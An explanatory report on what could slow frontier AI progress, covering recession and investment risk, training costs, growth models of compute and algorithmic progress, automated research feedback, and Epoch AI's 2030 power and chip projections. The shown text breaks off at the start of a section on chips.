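# What Could Slow AI Development: Recession, Computing Limits, Training Costs and Moral Objections

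## What frontier AI development needs and what could interrupt it

Frontier AI development means building frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have the most computing power for it. Some developers with much less computing power, including the leading Chinese laboratories, still compete on what their models can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, counts them as frontier developers too in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

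New generations of models have needed far more computing power than the ones before, and therefore more chips, electricity and money. This growth could be slowed by a recession, a shortage of chips or electricity, the cost of training, or a refusal by voters, governments or developers to continue.

### The inputs

AI models run on specialised chips, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. To work at speed, these chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed beside the processor. "Compute" means the computing power used to develop or run AI, or the stock of chips that supplies it. Analysts often measure the stock in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip, and the size of a calculation in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation).

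The chips sit in data centres that draw power on the scale of cities. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Models also need data to learn from. Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated that developers could use up the public stock of general text before 2027. It projected that images, video and synthetic data (material that AI models generate) would fill the gap. Generating synthetic data takes computing power, so using it to replace text would add to the demand for chips.

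Researchers decide what to try, and they are expensive, but computing power costs more. Epoch AI compiled accounts covering parts of 2025 for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In those periods, MiniMax spent roughly three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent roughly two and a half times as much.

More training compute generally yields a better model. Epoch AI reported that differences in training compute statistically account for a little under half of the variation between models' scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Better methods also let the same compute yield a more capable model, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from these methods. If a company trains with four times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient,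 its effective compute grows twelvefold.

Capability is harder to measure than compute. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Another is how quickly other models catch up with the leading ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. That gap had widened slightly since October 2025, so the best closed models were still improving at least as fast as the best open ones.

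### From experiments to revenue

Developers begin with experiments, in which they test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. The training run, the computation that produces the model, comes last and has two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge dataset. Developers then refine its behaviour in post-training, often by reinforcing answers that succeed.

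R&D compute includes experiments, automated researchers and training runs, but not service to customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, all with wide error bars. Their share of the arithmetic is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Still, a company that lost some of its compute could protect its next model for a while by cutting experiments, though it would then know less about what to build afterwards.

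To turn a training run into a sum of money, Denain and Wu use a simple formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's top speed that the run achieves. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. OpenAI's final training runs of 2024 together cost about $500 million. Each obstacle to progress affects a term in the formula. A shortage of chips raises the hourly price, and an end to hardware gains stops the peak speed from rising.

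Once the model is finished, the company runs it for paying customers. Running a trained model is called inference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Only $2.4 billion of that spending went to serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

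Developers fund the next model with revenue and with money raised on investors' expectations. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), build most of the data centres. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Epoch AI expected capital expenditure (capex) on AI, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

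Some companies have several roles in this loop. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). If Anthropic's customers spent less, Amazon and Google could lose as investors, computing suppliers and resellers at the same time.

The loop is also slow because compute has a long lead time, the time between deciding to add it and being able to use it. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic linked its 2026 revenue to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Developers must book much of their capacity before they know how much customers will want, The Indian Express noted in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Chips also take time to install after delivery. Manufacturers had sold AI chips worth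 about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimated that only 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

If investors lose confidence, the supply of compute may barely change for a year, because the chips are already on order. New capacity would take about as long to arrive after confidence recovered.

### Share prices, investment and recession

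An AI "crash" could mean any of three events: a fall in the price of AI shares, a fall in AI investment (what companies spend on chips, data centres and research), or a recession (a broad fall in economic activity that lasts more than a few months).

Share prices follow expected profits, so they can fall while spending continues. When US technology shares slid in early November 2026, Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026) reported worry that companies were spending so much with no clear date for a payoff. On 1 December Nvidia's shares were about 34% below their October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). The wider economy looked healthy. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that US manufacturing had expanded for eleven months in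 a row and that job openings had reached 7.7 million, the most since May 2024.

One event can still cause another. A company whose shares have fallen gets less money for each new share it sells, and a neocloud that depends on loans suffers if lenders grow nervous. Hyperscalers can pay from profits, but according to Epoch AI, capex already consumed most of their operating profits in 2026, which leaves them less to draw on in a bad year. A fall in AI investment could also weaken the economy, since AI capex of $1 trillion equals about 3% of US output.

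Recessions can also start outside the AI industry. Oil prices rose nearly 5% on 1 December after reports of attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and a lasting rise could hurt the economy. The effect on AI would depend on whether customers spent less on models and whether investors kept funding AI development.

A general cutback in AI investment would not necessarily affect frontier developers as much as others. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If total investment stalled, the leaders could keep adding compute for a time by taking a larger share, provided they could outbid everyone else. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's stock triples. They would hold about 80%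 within five years, and after that their compute could grow little faster than the total.

### What it means to slow down

AI progress can slow to a lower growth rate, suffer a one-time delay and then resume its old rate, or stop. These outcomes may look alike for the first year or two, but their long-term results differ greatly.

Suppose the compute used for the largest training run would otherwise grow fourfold each year, close to the trend Epoch AI reported for the years since 2010. In the table, the compute for today's largest run is set to 1.

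| Years from now | No obstacle (4× a year) | One-year delay, then 4× a year | Lower growth rate (2× a year) | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 256 | 32 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 1,024 | 1 |

The delay and the lower growth rate would each make a model that needs four times today's compute arrive one year late, in year 2. A model that needs about 1,000 times today's compute, the increase Epoch AI projected for 2030, would arrive in year 5 without any obstacle, in year 6 with the delay, and in year 10 with the lower growth rate. The lag from the delay stays at one year, while the lag from the lower growth rate grows by six months every year.

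How long an obstacle lasts therefore matters as much as how severe it is. If growth fell to twofold a year for two years and then returned to fourfold, the result would be a permanent lag of one year, the same as if growth had stopped for a year and then resumed. Even some of that lag could be made up, since researchers might find better methods during the slowdown and newer chips would be available when it ended.

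A complete stop is much harder to produce, because installed chips keep working. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the stock was 1 at the start of that year and 3 at the end, the year's purchases added 2. Adding 2 again every year would take the stock to 5, 7 and 9, which is growth of 67%, 40% and 29%. Chips have also become about 30% more cost-effective per year. With that improvement, flat spending would take the stock from 3 to 5.6, then 9.0, then 13.4 (this ignores chips that wear out). Epoch AI therefore saw no reason to expect a "wall" if spending levelled off, and pointed out that companies can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

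The most recent figures show that actual growth was far from levelling off. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page in autumn 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### An early list of obstacles

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, lists possible "speed bumps" on the way to AI. The first is an end to Moore's law, the long-running trend of fitting more and more transistors onto chips. Another is the exhaustion of easy discoveries, so that each new advance takes more research effort than the last. The paper also lists a collapse of society, during which science would largely halt, and disinclination, meaning that people might decide they don't want to build AI or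 might act to prevent others from building it.

Much of this still applies. Worries about Moore's law have widened into worries about whether the world can make enough chips and memory and generate enough electricity to run them. The question of whether easy discoveries will run out is now about algorithmic progress, and economists try to answer it with growth models. Disinclination covers moral objections, votes against data centres and companies' decisions to pause.

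The list had no entry for an ordinary recession, which is far milder and more frequent than the collapse of a society. But its largest omission was the cost of training. If compute for the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year from 2012 to 2026, it multiplied by more than 200 million. Cheaper chips offset only part of the cost of such growth. With 30% more computing per dollar each year, a fourfold increase in compute requires spending to roughly triple (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1), unless the developer runs its chips for longer or uses them more efficiently. The growth would end if nobody were willing to pay for the next tripling, even if nothing physical failed.

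By 2025, funding had moved to the top of lists of what could interrupt AI development. Epoch AI named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and bottlenecks in chips or energy among the most credible reasons AI could depart from its trend. It also named the automation of AI research, which would speed up development.

The cost of training also makes a recession matter more than it would have in 2012. When leading models were cheap to train, a downturn could affect AI research mainly by reducing money for salaries and grants. Now each generation of models needs several times more money than the last, so the field depends on investors who will keep increasing their investment, even when their other holdings are losing value.

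## Growth models of how AI progress depends on computing power

Because developers need compute for experiments as well as for training, a shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress too. How much it would slow AI overall depends on whether developers can keep finding better methods with fewer experiments. Researchers use growth models to study this question. These are sets of equations, mostly adapted from economics, in which the pace of discovery depends on the resources put into research.

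### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model simple enough to work through by hand. It concerns the 50% time horizon, which METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found to be doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The model has four quantities:

- $Y$, the 50% time horizon
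- $C$, the compute that goes into training
- $E$, the compute that goes into experiments
- $A$, the efficiency of the algorithms, so that $AC$ is effective compute

The time horizon depends only on effective compute:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

At this stage the only assumption about $F$ is that it is smooth. The second equation comes from a standard economic model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

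$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. The exponent $\lambda$ describes what extra experiments are worth. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the experimental compute doubles the speed. If it is lower, some of the extra experiments duplicate others or add little. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly the easy ideas run out. Dividing both sides by $A$ turns the speed into a growth rate, $g_A$:

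$$g_A \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

More experiments raise the growth rate of algorithms, while past success lowers it. Now suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate $g_E$. The top of the fraction then grows at the rate $\lambda g_E$ and the bottom at $\beta g_A$. If the bottom grows faster, algorithmic progress slows until the two rates match, and if the top grows faster, it speeds up until they match. Either way it settles at

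$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

The last step brings back the time horizon. Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which $Y$ rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate $g$ as the total, and the growth rate of the time horizon is

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

This makes horizon growth proportional to compute growth if $\gamma$ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that $\gamma$ was constant because OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025. If $\gamma$ had been changing, one would have sped up or slowed down relative to the other.

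Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the time horizon doubles every four months. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate falls from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 2.5 = 0.92, which is 66% of its old value. The time horizon's doubling time becomes 4 ÷ 0.66, or about six months. Going from 8-hour to 160-hour tasks takes 4.3 doublings, so it would take 26 months instead of 17. The next twentyfold increase would add another nine months to the delay.

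The full effect would take time to appear. With $\lambda$ near 1, the rate of algorithmic progress would take between six and seven months to move halfway from its old value to its new one.

If compute stopped growing, progress would slow gradually. If $\beta = 1$ and algorithmic efficiency is growing at a rate of threefold a year when compute stops growing, efficiency would then rise by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage. After five years, algorithms would be 6.5 times as efficient as when compute stopped growing, instead of 243 times if efficiency had kept tripling. With $\gamma = 0.45$, roughly the value that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the time horizon would grow 2.3-fold in those five years, compared with about 270-fold if compute had kept quadrupling every year.

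### Tests and projections

If $\gamma$ is constant, a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute should form a straight line for models built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues looked at Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and ran the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

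A single slope, fitted to all 30 data points, explained most of the variation within each family and benchmark (an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest one with too little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the R² rose to 0.949.

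The fit holds over roughly a ten-thousandfold range of compute, but it comes from only two families of models, Llama and Qwen. These data test only the link between effective compute and the time horizon. They don't test the most important assumption, which is that algorithms improve only as fast as experiments allow.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested a case where research depends on staff as well as compute. They gave human labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowered horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still contributes through both training and experiments, and because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

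The projected delays are based on OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, growth in compute slows from about 2028. Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that longer construction times and investors releasing money in stages could both cause such a slowdown. Under OpenAI's forecast, AI completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it completes them seven years later than if the trend continued. OpenAI has since changed its plans, so these projections are outdated.

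Delays are longer at 80% reliability than at 50% because AI reaches any given task length later at 80%, so more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason. This pattern does not depend on OpenAI's exact plans.

The delays would also be longer if $\gamma$ declined as models grew, and the dip among the largest models may be a sign of this. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for such a decline, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The delay is longer because each doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the last, and more of that compute has to accumulate after growth has slowed.

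### A sudden loss of compute

A developer could also lose compute it already has, for instance if a cloud provider failed or a government ordered it to switch off chips. Simulations in 2026 estimated the effect using a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI development speeds up as AI does more of the work. In the median case, a tenfold cut in R&D compute made progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

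A short calculation explains why the slowdown is less than tenfold. Let $X$ be the effective compute that has gone into the developer's best model so far, and let $T$ be the training compute it uses per year. Training adds $T \times A$ to $X$ each year, so capability grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{TA}{X}$$

The cut reduces $T$ tenfold but leaves $X$ unchanged, because the developer keeps the model it has already trained. Progress drops tenfold at first. It then partly recovers, because algorithms keep improving while $X$ grows slowly, and levels off once $X$ and $A$ grow at the same rate.

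Call the lasting slowdown $N$, and compare the developer that suffered the cut with an identical one that did not, at the moment when each reaches the same $X$. The developer with the cut has a tenth of the training compute but is only $N$ times slower, so its algorithms must be better by a factor of $10/N$. Better algorithms mean that more of the easy ideas have gone, which slows further discovery by $(10/N)^{\beta}$. Having fewer experiments also reduces research effort directly, by a factor of $r$. Together these give $N = r\,(10/N)^{\beta}$, or

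$$N = \left(r \cdot 10^{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

If ideas barely get harder to find ($\beta$ near 0), the slowdown equals $r$. If they get harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. With $r = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, it is √40, or about 6.3.

The AI Futures Model uses an $r$ of about 2.5, based on a poll of AI researchers on how much experimental compute matters. That gives a slowdown of 5 if $\beta$ is 1 and 6.3 if $\beta$ is 2, so the result is not very sensitive to $r$ or $\beta$.

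The sixfold figure is relative to a developer whose compute and staff stay flat. The developer would fall behind faster against a rival whose compute was still growing. The calculation also assumes that the cut falls equally on experiments, automated researchers and training runs, so a developer that could choose where to cut might lose less. But the calculation treats training as one continuous run, and the smaller budget would hurt more if a new design required the developer to start again from scratch.

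The timing of a slowdown in compute growth can matter as much as its size. In the AI Futures Model, with one forecaster's parameters, ending all growth in compute at the start of 2027 delayed the date when AI can do all of a leading developer's coding from 2030 to 2039. Ending growth at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031, because most of the necessary compute would already be running when growth stopped.

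### Whether better algorithms can replace compute

In both models, algorithmic progress depends heavily on experiments. The main objection is that progress may depend on them less than this, and that human researchers, or AI systems doing their work, could find better methods without more chips.

Each row of the table starts with compute growing fourfold a year and the time horizon doubling every four months. The figures are the time horizon's new doubling times once algorithmic progress has adjusted.

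| What drives algorithmic progress | Compute growth falls to 2.5× a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 6.0 months | No steady doubling; growth fades towards zero |
| Experimental compute and human staff | 5.6 months | 28 months |
| Independent of compute, at 3× a year | 4.9 months | 9.0 months |
| Independent of compute, at 10× a year | 4.6 months | 6.4 months |

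If compute growth slows modestly, the two sides' predicted doubling times differ by less than a month and a half. If compute stops growing, one side predicts that AI will keep improving quickly and the other that it will nearly stall.

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

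These estimates measure different things. MIRI's measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. One way to match it with less compute is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Somebody has to train the larger model first, so this kind of progress would slow if the leaders stopped scaling up.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from growing compute. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed innovations from small language models and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Their baseline was the LSTM, the standard design for language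 models until the transformer began replacing it in 2017.

At small scale, all the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient in total. Adding published estimates for some innovations they could not test, such as better datasets, brought the total to about 76. The 22,000 figure is almost 300 times that.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of 2023 training runs and estimated a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, added another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements added a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Counted in doublings, 88% of the total came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling,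 which both help more as training runs get larger.

If most gains are of this kind, a developer with fixed compute would make much less algorithmic progress too. It might also overlook promising methods, because their benefits would look modest in small experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme case of AI progress depending on computing power. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more compute.

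Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less pessimistic reading, in which researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. History can't show whether this reading is right, because frontier developers have not yet had to work with fixed compute for long.

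Epoch AI questioned the measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, objecting that the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, from tiny models to frontier ones, and did not test improvements in data, which may account for most of the gains. Epoch AI also noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if better methods help only in larger training runs. This is weaker evidence against the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which experiments also drive progress, because developers' total R&D compute was still growing.

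### Whether automated researchers can replace compute

If AI systems take over AI research, the supply of research labour could grow much faster than it could through hiring. Some forecasters expect this to cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating pace without additional hardware. Compute shortages would then slow AI progress far less.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour therefore grows in step with $A$, and by the growth equation, the growth rate of algorithms becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimated this ratio at between 0.4 and 3.6, with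 a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

This reasoning assumes that labour can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the possibility that it can't as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In the table below, labour and compute start with equal weight, compute stays fixed, and research effort starts at 1.

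| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the number of chips sets a ceiling on research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as more were discovered, which seems unlikely.

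Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily substitute compute for researchers, they should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. The estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2.58% more compute per researcher.

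Whitfill and Wu then changed only their measure of compute, counting how many experiments at close to frontier size a company could run. Frontier models grew enormously during those years, so each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

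Neither estimate is reliable. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the high estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold. The low estimate has a more serious problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year and assumed it was always one-third of training compute. That assumption fixes in advance the number of frontier-sized experiments, which they needed to observe. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

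The disagreement comes down to how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats as a key question. If methods that work in small models reliably work in large ones, careful researchers can make up for having fewer chips. Gundlach's results are consistent with this. The transformer's advantage was smaller in small models, but it was visible there and grew steadily with size, so someone who tested several small sizes could have projected it. AI researchers who got better at such projections would be less limited by computing power.

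AI systems that do research also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that lost chips would have to run fewer experiments, fewer of these AI systems, or both.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI was already improving itself fast enough for progress to accelerate without growth in compute or staff. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single score. In past data, each doubling of effective compute added about 4.5 points to that score. They also assumed that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been growing about threefold a year.

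These figures imply that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. For the process to sustain itself, that gain has to raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% for each ECI point.

The actual figure was probably lower. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the ECI scores of Claude models had risen by 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Even that is likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

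Their threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guessed, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. The fourfold gain that Anthropic reported would then exceed it. A twofold gain, the top of the range METR found in a survey of technical workers, comes to about 4% per point and would still fall below the threshold.

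A direct test by METR suggests that AI agents run out of research ideas sooner than people do. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns fell more slowly. The result comes from one run on one task, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

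Adding automated researchers may not help in proportion to their number either. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that limits on dividing work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of them. Other models leave such limits out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI labour can replace human labour and sets aside shortages of compute for training and experiments.

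Cunningham and colleagues also model the loop in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. A recession could weaken this loop even if chips were plentiful, because customers would spend less on each improvement. How much it would weaken depends largely on investors, and Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured well how financing costs respond to gains in capability.

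## Engineering projections of the limits on computing power

The growth models take the supply of compute as given, whereas engineering projections estimate it. Forecasters project how much electricity and data and how many chips developers could obtain by a certain year, then work out how large a training run these would support.

In August 2024, Epoch AI used this method in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would take it from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

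For each input, Epoch AI estimated the total supply in 2030, the share that one developer could put into a single run, and the amount of training that this share would allow. For electricity, the last step is a multiplication:

$$\text{training run (FLOP)} = \text{power (watts)} \times \text{FLOP per joule} \times \text{duration (seconds)}$$

Every number in such a chain is uncertain, so the forecasters gave each one a range and simulated many combinations. They also assumed that fast growth in chip production would tend to go with fast growth in power supply, since heavy investment would drive both.

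| Limit | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | Does not depend on supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

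Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. But at the low end of its range for power, fourfold annual growth would end in about 2028. Epoch AI also did not settle whether anyone would pay for the necessary chips, which it expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Electricity

The estimate of how much power a 2030 training run would need starts from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model in 2024 with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but networking, other processors and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. The cluster therefore needed 27 megawatts (MW).

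A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but it would not need 5,000 times the power. Chips had been gaining about 28% a year in energy efficiency, which comes to roughly a factor of 4 by 2030. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the arithmetic per joule. Training runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, so Epoch AI expected them to last three times as long. Together these changes divide the power requirement by 24:

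$$27\text{ MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 6\text{ GW}$$

A longer training run spreads the same energy over more days, so the data centre draws less power at any moment. If runs still lasted 72 days in 2030, the largest would need about 17 GW.

Epoch AI estimated how much power a developer could get, starting from the roughly 40 GW of US data-centre capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, compared with 3 GW at the end of 2023. If the largest company held a third of the 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, it would have 8 GW, slightly more than the run needed.

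This margin is sensitive to the growth rate because it is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 11 GW would remain for AI, and the largest run could draw about 3 GW. At 20% growth, the largest run could draw about 15 GW.

Finding 6 GW of power in one place would be difficult. The biggest US power station, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and much of the output of existing plants is already under contract. A 5 GW campus could still complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the run lasted more than 300 days.

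The developer could instead spread the training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra. Each site would process its own part of the data and exchange results with the others before each update to the model. Even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, this exchange would add only about 0.11 seconds of signal delay per update. That would allow 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The sites would also have to exchange huge amounts of data, but laying more fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

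More money could also expand some parts of the power supply. Gas plants and solar farms can take less than two years to build. But transmission lines take about ten years, new power plants waited five years on average to connect to the US grid, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Because of these delays, Epoch AI assumed that supply would grow only as fast as utilities and independent analysts forecast.

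The cost of generating the power is a smaller problem. For an H100 that costs $30,000, building and running gas power for it would add at most about $6,000, or 20%. The share would rise to about 40% by 2030, because a dollar would buy eight times as much computing and each unit of computing would need a quarter of the power, so the power needed per dollar of chips would double. A developer that accepted this cost and planned three to five years ahead could get far more electricity than forecast. Epoch AI therefore considered power easier to expand than chip production, even though it expected power to run short first.

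### Chips

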